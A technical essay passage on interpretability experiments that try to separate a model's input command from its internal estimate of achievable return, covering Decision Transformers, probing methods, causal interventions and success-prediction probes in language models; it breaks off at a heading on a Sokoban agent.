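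The design only works if the model sometimes fails to do what the user asks. *Decision Transformer Pocket*, a small personal project, crosses two target returns with three starting positions in a corridor, where a nearby reward is worth 0.4 and a treasure behind a locked door is worth 1. The model took the nearby reward in all 300 episodes with a target of 0.4 and the treasure in all 300 episodes with a target of 1. The command therefore equals the achieved return for every combination of target and starting position, so no probe could separate them. The experimenter would have to add targets that the model cannot reach, or starting positions from which it cannot reach the treasure.

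### Running the test

Most environments are at least partly random, so the experimenter needs many runs per cell to measure the conditioned value. If single returns have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 30 runs, the number Yang and Zhang used, has a standard error of 0.37. The difference between two cells then has a standard error of 0.52, which is small enough to detect a gap of 2 points. Showing that two cells have nearly the same value takes more runs. With 300 per cell, the standard error of the difference would fall to 0.16.

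The simplest place to read the activations is the first state token of each run. At that point, the timestep is the same in every cell, the robot has not yet received any rewards, and the context contains only one return token. This removes several confounds that affect probes later in an episode. The experimenter then fits one linear probe to predict the command and another to predict the cell's average return.

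A real experiment needs far more than two starting states, because a linear probe on a 128-entry activation vector can fit six cells perfectly, whatever the network computes. The experimenter should therefore test the probes on combinations of state and command held out from training. Suppose a probe only adds a contribution from the room to a contribution from the command. Fitted to five of the six cells, it predicts 7.2 for the remaining one, the small room under command 10, where the true value is 4. On all six cells, this kind of probe explains 80% of the variance, so the error is easy to miss without a held-out cell.

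The starting states should also include some that look different but are worth the same, because a value probe could just be counting visible parcels. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, had a similar problem with agents that play Pong and receive no command. They searched the policy network for directions that behave like value in Pong, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but the directions they found tracked which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. They located value in the policy network only with probes trained on the outputs of a separate value network, and they did not measure how accurate those probes were.

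Even if the network contains an estimate, a value probe may mix it with the command. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for linear classifiers that leave the widest possible margin between two classes. Such a classifier will use a correlated feature that separates the hardest examples, even if the correct feature alone would be enough to classify every example. The remedy is to choose cells in which the command and the value are as weakly correlated as possible.

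Using only commands above 8 would reduce the correlation to zero, but the value would then depend only on the room. A better design adds states where a higher command lowers the return. In the safe-or-gamble example, raising the command from 4 to 10 lowers the conditioned value from 4 to 2.

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) used a crossed design of this kind on language models, sorting their answers by whether they were correct and whether the model, when asked afterwards, judged them correct. The two usually agree, so a probe for correctness might instead detect the model's opinion of its answer. Lu therefore compared correct answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed.

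An ordinary correctness direction, computed from the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers, tended to rank the wrong but endorsed answers higher. This happened in all eight tests where Lu computed the direction on one subject, such as mathematics, and applied it to another. Lu also shows that, if the two variables have roughly additive effects on the activations, a direction computed from cases where they agree will follow whichever has the larger effect. The command enters a Decision Transformer as an input, so it could easily have a larger effect than an estimate of value.

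### Conditional probing

The value probe needs a fair competitor. A linear function of the room and the command already explains 80% of the variance in the example, so the question is whether the activations add anything to that. Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, answers it with two probes. One receives a baseline $B$ together with the activations $\phi(X)$, and the other receives the baseline together with zeros:

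$$\text{Perf}([B; \phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

Perf is the probe's performance on held-out data. If it is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, the difference estimates

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, \phi(X))$$

where $Y$ is the quantity to predict and $\mathcal V$ is the chosen family of probes, such as linear ones. $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach with the given inputs.

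In the warehouse, $B$ would contain the room and the command. If the activations contain the smaller of the command and the number of parcels, a linear probe with access to them explains 100% of the variance, and the conditional score is 20 percentage points. If the activations contain only a copy of the command, the score is zero.

Subtracting the scores of two separate probes, one on the activations and one on the baseline, can give the wrong answer. Suppose the activations contain only the correction that turns the linear prediction into the true value. This correction explains 20% of the variance by itself, so the subtraction gives −61 points, even though the activations contain exactly the information the baseline lacks. Conditional probing again gives 20 points.

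Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in the language model RoBERTa. Part-of-speech information seemed to fade in later layers, but the portion that was not available from the input embeddings persisted much deeper.

The objection by Pimentel and colleagues still holds for a probe with unlimited power, which could calculate the minimum from the inputs and would gain nothing from the activations. A linear probe can't calculate the minimum, so the activations can give it usable information even though they add no Shannon information to the full input. The baseline must include the state as well as the command, because otherwise the activations will score well simply because they contain information about the room.

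A positive conditional score still has two ordinary explanations. First, even an untrained network applies nonlinear functions to its inputs, and some of these may happen to help a linear probe, so the experimenter should repeat the measurement on an untrained copy. Second, the network must compute a driving speed, which in this example is closely related to how many parcels the robot will collect. The experimenter can control for this by adding the predicted action to the baseline or by including rooms where the same speed leads to different parcel counts.

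A conditional score near zero is evidence against an estimate that a linear probe can read at that layer, but the estimate could still be elsewhere or in a nonlinear form. Before trusting a negative result, the experimenter can test the same procedure on a model known to contain a forecast. If the conditional score is positive but the probe's output in the small room rises when the command goes from 6 to 10, the output still partly reflects the command. An output that changes with the room but never with the command is evidence for a behaviour value and against a conditioned one.

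### Changing one quantity and holding the other fixed

An estimate can pass all these tests without affecting the model's actions. To find out whether the network uses it, the experimenter has to change the candidate estimate while holding the command fixed, and then do the reverse.

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for selective changes of this kind in language models. While a model completes "Paris is in the continent of", they replace part of its activations with those from a sentence about Tokyo, which should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same replacement should leave the model's completion of "People in Paris speak" as "French". The final score averages the success rates for making the intended changes and for leaving other facts unchanged.

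A Decision Transformer outputs only actions, so researchers can't read its command and its estimate separately from its output. They have to work out which action each hypothesis predicts. Suppose a network with an estimate compares it with the command, and drives faster if the estimate is below the command and slower if it is above. The table starts from a run in the large room under command 6, where the conditioned value is also 6. The "candidate" is the activation pattern found with the value probe.

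| Intervention | If the candidate is a copy of the command that sets the speed | If it is an estimate that the network compares with the command | If it is an estimate that the network does not use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the candidate from the large room under command 10 | faster, as if the command were 10 | slower, because the forecast of 8 exceeds 6 | no change |
| Insert the candidate from the small room under command 6 | no change, because the copy is 6 in both rooms | faster, because the forecast of 4 is below 6 | no change |
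| Change the command to 10 but hold the candidate at its original value | no change | faster than under an ordinary command of 10, because the forecast is 4 too low instead of 2 | faster, as under an ordinary command of 10 |

The first intervention is the most useful because speed should change in opposite directions depending on whether the candidate is a copy or an estimate. In the third, the experimenter has to reset the candidate at every later layer, since the network might otherwise recompute it from the new command. The prediction that nothing changes if the candidate is a copy also assumes that the network has no other copy to use.

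The predictions in the middle column depend on how the network uses its estimate. For example, it might have learned from hopeless recordings to slow down when the estimate is low. The experimenter can check this in a real situation, such as a large room where a locked gate leaves only 4 parcels within reach. If the candidate is an estimate that the network uses, inserting the value 4 should make the robot drive as it does in that room.

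Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, use this kind of comparison to define steerability. Their edit moves an activation vector $z$ along the probe's weights $w$, until the probe's output has changed from $v$ to $v'$:

$$\tilde z = z + \frac{v' - v}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

This edit will usually change the output of the command probe as well. If the command probe has weights $c$, the experimenter can first remove the part of $w$ that points along $c$, and then move along what remains:

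$$w_\perp = w - \frac{w^\top c}{\|c\|^2}\, c \qquad \tilde z = z + \frac{v' - v}{w^\top w_\perp}\, w_\perp$$

The value probe's output now changes by the same amount as before, while the command probe's output stays fixed. The edit must be longer than the original one by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $c$. At $\rho = 0.99$, the factor is about 7. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) proves the same limit for linear edits that delete one direction and preserve another. Such edits become impossible when the two directions coincide.

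Large edits can put the network into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this often happens with standard methods, including activation patching. An edit can also work by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal runs, though researchers dispute how common this is (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026). So if the robot slows down after an edit, the candidate can affect its speed but may not do so in ordinary runs. Inserting values from real runs and keeping the edits small make both problems less likely.

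Erasing the candidate is harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues show that if a probe has mixed two features, erasing what it found damages both, so a drop in performance would not show that the model had been using the estimate. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) develops ways to erase one concept while keeping information relevant to another task, but these methods need correct labels for both.

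If the first intervention makes the robot drive faster, that is strong evidence that the candidate functions as a command. If neither of the first two interventions has any effect, the network probably doesn't use the candidate, provided that the edit lasted long enough to matter. Bhardwaj and colleagues injected extra progress at the first layer of their robot policy's language model, but probe readings at all later layers were unchanged, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. The network may not use progress to choose actions, or the injection may have missed the direction it uses.

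### MemoryDT

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Joseph Bloom tried activation patching on MemoryDT, a Decision Transformer with only three layers. The agent sees a key or a ball at the start, walks down a corridor, and has to turn toward the matching object at the end. Reaching that object earns a reward, and reaching the other one ends the episode with no reward. MemoryDT nearly always goes to the correct object under a command of about 0.9, and goes to the wrong one under a command of 0.

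The only reward comes at the end of the episode, so the return-to-go input stays the same until then, and all nine timesteps in the context contain the same number. Changing a single return token would put two different commands in one episode, which never happened in training. Bloom therefore changed all the return tokens together.

The measurement was the logit difference between turning left and turning right, which is the difference between the network's scores for the two actions before the softmax. It was −0.066 in the "clean" run, meaning that the model had almost no preference, and −5.096 in the "corrupted" run with the other command, meaning a strong preference for turning right. Bloom then measured how much of the gap each component restored:

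$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

The feed-forward part of layer 1 restored 0.87, which corresponds to a logit difference of about −0.72. The feed-forward part of the next layer restored nothing. Bloom wrote, "Maybe I've made a mistake here somewhere but that just seems weird", and added that such interventions take the model off its normal distribution. The pattern may not be an error, because layer 1 could write its result into the residual stream, from which it reaches the output without passing through the next feed-forward part.

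There is also some doubt about which command belongs to which run. Bloom gives the clean command as 0 and the corrupted one as 0.90, but reports elsewhere that in this situation the model's choice of action is uncertain under 0.9 and that it turns right 88% of the time under 0, which suggests the opposite assignment. The restored fractions are the same either way.

The experiment located a component that carries the effect of the command, but it did not locate an estimate. Changing the command from 0 to 0.9 also changes the conditioned value, because the model goes from failing as commanded to usually succeeding. In another test, Bloom kept the command fixed and swapped the key for a ball at the start, which moved the logit difference from −0.066 to −8.275. The swap changes which turn is correct, but the task is presumably about equally easy with either object, so the test doesn't compare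 two cases with the same command and clearly different values.

A sequel, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, came closer to a crossed design. It combined all four arrangements of the objects with commands of 0 and 0.892. In most of the eight combinations, directly changing the model's internal feature for the starting object reversed its choice of direction. But that feature describes the environment, and the experiment included no probe for value. The sequel left how MemoryDT uses its command to future work, but mentions unpublished signs that the network distinguishes discrete ranges of return. If so, two commands in the same range would have the same effect on later layers, and an experimenter would have to choose commands from different ranges.

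Other architectures would make the test easier. In the redesign by Wang and colleagues, the command enters only after the transformer, so a value probe inside the transformer can't be reading the command. The probe also can't find a value conditioned on the current command, because such a value could appear only after the command enters. Wang and colleagues also tested an ordinary Decision Transformer with its earlier return tokens blocked, which performed slightly better than the original. This version would suit the causal tests well, because the command enters the transformer at a single token.

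### The nearest published test

No published study appears to have run the full crossed design on an outcome-conditioned model, measuring the conditioned value in every cell and using separate probes for command and value. Bhardwaj and colleagues came closest in their work on Pi0.5, a robot policy whose command is a sentence. Their probe for the fraction of the task remaining explained 95% of the variation.

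They then changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, while keeping the camera images and the robot's position the same. The probe's output hardly changed. A robot that has nearly finished moving the pear has barely started on the apple, so an estimate of progress toward the command should have jumped back toward 1. The probe apparently relied on the images and not the command, which is the opposite error to copying the command.

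Bhardwaj and colleagues next trained a probe at a later layer on data that included the swapped instructions, all labeled 1. The probe's output stayed near 1 after a swap and fell normally under the original instruction, but it explained only 33% of the variation in progress. They assumed the label of 1, because they never ran the robot under the swapped instructions to see how long it would take. A probe could learn to output 1 whenever the instruction doesn't match what the robot is doing, without information about how much work the new task requires. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to stop the robot partway through a task, give it the new instruction, and record over many runs how often it succeeds and how long it takes.

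## Evidence that models estimate their own success

Designers can train a model to output a forecast of its return, which removes the need for a probe. But the forecast may describe the recorded agents' returns rather than the model's own.

### A Decision Transformer that predicts its own return tokens

Chen and colleagues built a variant of this kind for Key-to-Door, a grid world with three rooms. The first room holds a key, the second is empty and the third has a door. The agent earns a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key. The training episodes came from agents that moved at random. The network predicts return tokens as well as actions. No user enters a target, so the network predicts even the first return token.

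During an episode, the network's predicted probability of reward changed in response to events, and its attention concentrated on decisive moments such as picking up the key. Copying the previous return token can't explain the changes in the prediction. Since there was no reward before the end of the episode, copying would have produced a constant output.

The variant does estimate an expected return, as its training objective requires, but the estimate describes the agents in the recordings. Random movement earned the reward in 3.1% of episodes, whereas a standard Decision Transformer, trained on 10,000 random episodes and commanded to succeed, earned it in 94.6%. An accurate forecast of the recordings would start at the behaviour value, about 0.03, which is roughly 30 times lower than the commanded model's chance of success.

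### Turning the forecast into a target

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained a single network on 41 Atari games. Their recordings came from agents at every stage of learning, from beginner to expert. A user would have to find a suitable target return for each game, so Lee and colleagues let the network propose its own. They changed the order of the tokens at each step to

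$$\text{observation},\ \text{return},\ \text{action},\ \text{reward}$$

In the original Decision Transformer, the return comes before the current observation, so the model could not use that observation to predict it. In the new order, the network first processes the observation, which is the screen, and then gives a probability for each possible return. Returns are rounded to whole numbers between −20 and 100. The network learns these probabilities from the recorded returns, just as it learns to predict actions.

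The forecast covers beginners as well as experts, so a typical return from it would lead to mediocre play. At run time, the program therefore tilts the forecast toward high returns:

$$P_{\text{tilted}}(R) \propto P(R \mid \text{context})\, \exp\!\left(\kappa\, \frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right), \qquad \kappa = 10$$

The exponential stands for the probability that an expert is playing, given the return $R$. $R_{\text{low}}$ and $R_{\text{high}}$ are the ends of the return range. The program samples a return from the tilted distribution and gives it to the network as the target, and the network predicts the action. At the next step, the program samples a new target from a new forecast instead of subtracting the last reward from the old target.

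In the safe-or-gamble example, a perfect forecast gives the returns 0, 4 and 10 probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The effect of the tilt depends on the return range:

| | No tilt | Tilt with range 0 to 10 | Tilt with range −20 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of target 0 (model gambles) | 40% | 0.02% | 30.1% |
| Probability of target 4 (model plays safe) | 50% | 1.2% | 52.6% |
| Probability of target 10 (model gambles) | 10% | 98.8% | 17.3% |
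| Average target | 3 | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| Expected return of the resulting policy | 3 | 2.02 | 3.05 |

With a range that fits the task, the forecast averages 3, the program almost always selects 10 as the target, and the resulting policy has an expected return of about 2. So a target from the model's own forecast can be as poor a prediction as one that a user types in. With the range that Lee and colleagues used for Atari, the tilt toward high returns is much weaker, because 10 points are a small part of that 120-point range. The average target is still higher than the expected return.

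Without a tilt, the two agree. Sampling a return from the forecast and then an action for that return reproduces β, so a forecast of β's results is also a forecast of the model's own. The tilt changes the policy to

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\; \mathbb{E}_\beta\!\left[e^{\lambda R} \mid s, a\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\kappa}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}$$

which favours actions with rare but very high returns. When $\lambda = 1$, a return of 10 has a weight of about 22,000 and a return of 4 has a weight of 55. The gamble's average weight is about 4,400, although its average return is half that of the safe action.

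Making a new forecast at every step helps after bad luck, but only once the agent has gambled. In the two-room version, an accurate forecast in the Lose room gives the return 0 a probability of 1. The tilt can't raise a probability of zero, so the target drops to 0 instead of staying at 10.

On Atari, Multi-Game Decision Transformer scored 126% of human performance, compared with 101% for its training data. Both figures are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the scores. A forecast that was accurate for the agents in that data would therefore tend to underestimate the model's scores, while the tilted target could be too high.

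### Choosing targets from the data

Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, found problems with both the tilt and the forecast. In some games, the tilt could select targets between 60 and 100 even though no recorded episode had a return that high. Their method, MTRO, replaces the exponential with a ratio calculated from each game's recordings. For each return, the ratio is the fraction of episodes with that return that came from the last 10% of the recorded agent's training, which they count as expert play.

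The quality of the target MTRO selects depends on whether the recorded agent improved. If the agent in the safe-or-gamble recordings had learned to always play safe by the end, only the return 4 would count as expert. MTRO would then select 4 as the target, and the model would achieve it. If the agent still gambled half the time at the end, the expert fraction would be about the same for every return, and there would be almost no tilt.

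MTRO also corrects the forecast. Over the first 20 steps of a game, it measures how far the average forecast is from the distribution of returns in the recordings, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It then combines the two:

$$\log P_{\text{target}}(R) = \log P(\text{expert} \mid R) + \frac{1}{1+D} \log P(R \mid \text{context}) + \frac{D}{1+D} \log \frac{N(R)}{N} + \text{const.}$$

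Here $N(R)/N$ is the share of recorded episodes with return $R$. If $D = 1$, the forecast and the recordings have equal weight.

On 39 Atari games, MTRO raised the interquartile mean score by 28%, from 1.35 to 1.73 times human performance, without retraining the network. The new tilt alone raised it to 1.61, and the corrected forecast alone to 1.37. Scores rose by more than 10% in 14 games and fell by more than 10% in four. These scores show that MTRO chooses better commands, but not that the model predicts its own results better, because Tatematsu and Wachi compared the forecasts with recorded returns rather than the returns the model went on to achieve.

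### Value neurons in language models

A language model has no separate input for a return, but a user can request a result in the prompt, such as a correct answer or a program that passes every test. The value of a partly written answer is the probability that the model will complete it correctly. Researchers can estimate this by having the model finish many answers and checking them. Probes trained on such data predict the model's own success, whereas the Atari forecasts were based on other agents' results.

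Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, searched for individual activations that carry this value. They motivate the search with a formula for an idealised optimal policy, whose randomness depends on a temperature $\tau$:

$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau}$$

They suggest that a capable policy may therefore encode information about value, though they don't claim to prove it. The formula also allows the opposite conclusion, because the overall level of value cancels out, as it does in a Decision Transformer.

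The researchers used temporal-difference learning to train their probe, a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, on the model's own solutions. They then removed the input activations with the smallest weights until less than 1% were left, and called the rest value neurons. The probe predicted success about as well from these as from all the activations.

The usual measure for such probes is the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. Across four models and two benchmarks, value neurons read before the model began its answer had an average AUROC of 0.67. Question length alone reached 0.62, and for Qwen3.5-0.8B it predicted success better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. At the end of the answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8, but by then the probe's output could reflect an assessment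 of the completed answer rather than a forecast.

Xu and colleagues also set value neurons to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one layer at a time, and compared the effect with zeroing an equal number of other activations. The table shows accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark, averaged over layers 2 to 5.

| Activations set to zero (1% of a layer) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random choice | 74.6% |
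| Chosen with a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
| Largest weights | 71.6% |
| Chosen by Wanda, a method for finding important weights | 65.8% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |

In layer 5, accuracy fell to 1.2%. Zeroing value neurons in layer 2 reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8%, but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points.

The model needs these activations to solve mathematical problems, but it may not use them to estimate success. Activations that identify the type of problem, for example, could help the model solve it and also help a probe predict whether the solution will be correct. The contrast with factual recall may also arise because an error can affect more later steps in a long solution than in a short factual answer. A more direct test would be to raise or lower the supposed estimate and see whether the model checks its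 work more often or changes its approach.

Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary. They note that probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons might overlap with unusually large activations. Zeroing the largest activations in layer 2 did not reduce performance, so overlap with those is a less likely explanation for the effect of zeroing value neurons. Zeroing another group of outlying activations reduced performance by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 points for value neurons in the same layer.

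All the prompts asked for a correct solution, so the probe can't have used that demand to tell likely successes from likely failures. The supposed estimate therefore isn't a copy of the command, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would change if the command did.

### How much of the signal is question difficulty

Probes can score much higher than 0.67 before a model has written anything. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 444 programming tasks and read its activations at the last token of each prompt. A linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the program would pass its tests. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every activation.

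The signal is thus largely independent of prompt length, but it could still reflect task difficulty. The tasks ranged from easy to hard and Di Cicco did not control for difficulty, so a probe that detects hard tasks would score well without any information specific to this model.

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) measured how well task difficulty alone predicts failure. They used datasets in which language-model agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, attempted each task several times. In one example, an agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 attempts. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every attempt at that task the same prediction.

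The same happened in a dataset of about 80,000 attempts at software tasks. Failure rates alone gave an AUROC of 0.945 overall, but exactly 0.5 when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts by the same model at the same task. In this stricter comparison, predictors scored 0.543 after reading the first five turns of an attempt and 0.653 after reading 20. In a second dataset, they stayed near 0.5 even after 20. Linear probes on the agents' hidden states were also weak early in an attempt.

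The stricter comparison, between attempts at the same question, is useful for judging predictions made during an attempt, but it is the wrong test for a probe that reads only the prompt. Before the first token, all attempts at a question have the same activations, and they differ only in the tokens sampled afterwards. Even a perfect estimate of the model's chance of success would therefore score 0.5 within a question, which is chance level. A better test is whether the probe predicts this model's results more accurately than the question's general difficulty does.

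Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, made this comparison using problems from a school mathematics competition, each with a difficulty rating based on the students' results. Linear probes read activations just before the model's answer and predicted either the human rating or the model's own success rate. The table gives rank correlations for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with three settings for how much it reasons.

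| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for human difficulty | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Probe for the model's success rate | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Success rate predicted from the words in the question | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Success rate predicted from question length | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The activations contained much clearer information about what students find hard than about what the model finds hard. But at all three settings, a probe trained on the model's results predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did, so some of the signal is specific to the model.

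Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that success becomes harder to read from the activations as reasoning increases. Their baselines suggest that success also becomes harder to predict by any method. The word-based prediction's correlation falls by nearly as much as the probe's, so the probe's lead stays between 0.15 and 0.19. They also estimated each GPT-OSS success rate from only five attempts. If the true rate is 0.9, the estimate has a standard error of 0.13, which could hide much of the difference between questions the model usually solves.

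### Signals during reasoning

Once the model has begun to reason, its attempts at the same question differ, and a probe could detect that a particular attempt is going wrong. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this on Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs the same layers four times for each token. The model had to judge from given facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in responses that had not stated an answer by that point.

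| Questions and baseline | AUROC of baseline | AUROC of hidden states | AUROC of both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set; probabilities of the generated tokens | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 |
| Second set; probabilities of the generated tokens | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 |
| Second set; token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 |

The question features included prompt length and the number of proof steps. With these in the baseline, the gain from the hidden states on the second set fell by about two thirds. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining gain, from −0.006 to 0.109, included zero. Part of the fall may come from a change in method, because Kirin's earlier way of combining the features gave the baseline almost no weight.

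Kirin then compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which holds difficulty fixed. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, where chance is 50%. A simple classifier that used only the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the information was also in the visible text. Both may have detected how early the model committed to an answer. In most pairs, it committed earlier in the incorrect response. The probe's success was concentrated in those pairs, and it was right only 52% of the time in the rest.

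The same comparison was inconclusive on grade-school mathematics (53%) and on a related model (57%). Kirin also tried without success to improve the model's answers during generation, for example by steering its activations or giving more computation to questions the probe marked as hard. A probe can thus find some information about success beyond question difficulty, at least on this logic task, but the model may not use it.

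### Changing the demanded result

None of these language-model studies varied the demanded result while keeping the question fixed. The nearest comparison is in the work by Lugoloobi and colleagues, where changing the reasoning setting changes the model's chance of success on the same question. However, they trained a separate probe for each setting, so the results don't show whether a single internal estimate rises when the model can reason for longer. The level of effort also differs from a demanded result.

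A direct experiment could use a programming task with 20 tests, where the prompt asks for a program that passes either at least 5 tests or all 20. Suppose the demand makes no difference to the programs the model writes, and that they pass 12 tests on average, at least 5 in 90% of attempts, and all 20 in 30%.

| Quantity | Prompt demands at least 5 | Prompt demands all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Number demanded | 5 | 20 |
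| Expected number of tests passed | 12 | 12 |
| Probability of meeting the demand | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The activation along a direction that copies the demand would rise from the first prompt to the second. It would stay the same along a direction that estimates the number of tests passed, and fall along one that estimates the chance of meeting the demand. If every prompt asks for all 20 tests, as success studies in effect do, the demand is constant and the two estimates usually rise and fall together from task to task.

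The experimenter would have to run the model many times under each prompt, because a higher demand might lead it to write better programs. Varying both the task and the demand gives the crossed design that separates a command from an estimate in a Decision Transformer. Some tasks should be easy enough that the model nearly always passes all 20 tests. On those tasks, the model would probably meet the demand under both prompts, but a probe that had only learned to associate high demands with failure would still predict failure when the prompt asked for all 20.

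## What it takes to show that a model plans toward its input

A model plans if it computes what candidate actions would lead to and compares those results with a target. Suppose the warehouse robot collects 6 parcels whenever a user enters 6, and a probe also decodes 6 from its activations. These observations don't establish that the robot's model plans to collect 6 parcels, because they don't show how it arrives at its actions. The claim that it plans has four premises, and each needs different evidence.

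| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The activations represent the command | A probe decodes the command |
| The command changes the actions | The model acts differently when it gets different commands in the same state |
| The model computes what candidate actions would lead to | Probes decode the results of actions that the agent has not yet taken, and do so better than probes on the raw input |
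| The model chooses by comparing those results with the command | Changing a computed result, with the command fixed, changes the action as the comparison predicts |

Decoding the command from the activations supports only the premise that the activations represent it. This is a modest finding, since a probe could also decode the command from an untrained network. If the robot also follows its commands, they evidently change its actions. But a robot that picked its actions from the table of counts in Srivastava and colleagues would respond to commands too, without computing any consequences.

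A network can also model its environment without using the model to choose actions. *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (Yun, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) trained a transformer to follow instructions such as "go to the grey key" in a grid world. One version received only the instruction, the starting layout and the actions so far, plus the final state in half of its training examples. A probe could still locate the agent with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 10.2% for a network with random weights. The network had learned where moves lead, but the probe tested this only for moves already in the input, whereas a planner has to predict where its possible next moves would lead.

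### A transformer that follows its command by rules

Joseph Bloom's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* is a good test case because the model is small enough to trace from input to action. The agent must cross a grid to a goal square while obstacles move at random. It gets up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and fewer the longer it takes. If it walks into a wall or an obstacle, it loses 1 point and the episode ends. An agent that neither reaches the goal nor hits anything gets 0. The training episodes came from a PPO agent that was still learning, so they include both clumsy and competent play.

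Bloom tried transformers with up to two layers and nine timesteps of context. The most reliable one had a single layer, two attention heads and vectors of 128 numbers, and received only the current state and the return-to-go. Bloom also removed the normalisation steps, which made it possible to split each action's score into contributions from the model's components.

The graph of achieved return against commanded return was S-shaped instead of straight. Achieved returns matched the command at −1, 0 and about 0.9, but a command of 0.3 produced returns closer to 0.8. Bloom points out that the training data contained no returns between −1 and 0 and few low positive ones. A low positive return also requires reaching the goal at a particular late moment, which moving obstacles make difficult. A commenter objected that random delays could average out, and Bloom agreed that this might be right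 with unlimited data.

| | Command −1 | Command 0 | Command 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded episodes with this return | end in a collision | contain no collision and never reach the goal | reach the goal quickly |
| Model avoids obstacles | no | yes | yes |
| Model avoids the goal | yes | yes | no |
| Model avoids walls | yes | yes | yes |

The command clearly changes the actions. When the command is −1, the agent stays out of the goal square. Imitation would also produce this behavior, because no recorded episode with a return of −1 contains a step into the goal, so it doesn't show that the agent is trying to fail.

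To find out which components produce these behaviours, Bloom ablated them one at a time, replacing each one's output with its average. Ablating one attention head made the agent walk into obstacles under a command of 0.9. Under a command of −1, ablating the other head made it enter the goal from above, and ablating the feed-forward part made it enter from the left.

Some of the model's behaviour comes down to simple arithmetic. The environment describes each square with an object code and a colour code. By Bloom's rough calculation, the codes of the square ahead add the following to the model's preference for going forward over turning right:

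$$0.27 \times \text{object code} - 0.742 \times \text{colour code}$$

A wall (codes 2 and 5) gives −3.17, the goal (8 and 1) gives 1.42, and an obstacle (6 and 2) gives only 0.14, so the model needs another mechanism to avoid obstacles. The return token pushes the agent forward whenever the obstacle-avoiding head attends to it. If the square ahead is occupied, the head attends to the state token instead, and a high object code there lowers the score for going forward.

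Bloom summarises the model as a set of learned rules, each of which maps a command and a feature of the state to an action. One rule might be not to go forward when the command is 0.9 and there is an obstacle ahead. Such a rule can produce the same action as a forecast of the collision, but two findings fit rules better. First, hitting a wall loses 1 point, as does hitting an obstacle, so both should be equally suitable under a command of −1 if the model compares forecasts with the command. But the model avoided walls under every command. Second, stepping into the goal has the same result from above as from the left, but different components prevented the step from each direction.

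Neither finding is decisive, since a planner could also have a habit of avoiding walls, and Bloom did not probe for forecasts. Bloom considers the analysis a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence. Bloom chose the training settings to make the model easy to interpret, and did not explain some of its behaviour, such as a tendency to move clockwise. A larger model with more layers might work differently.

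### Plans in a Sokoban agent

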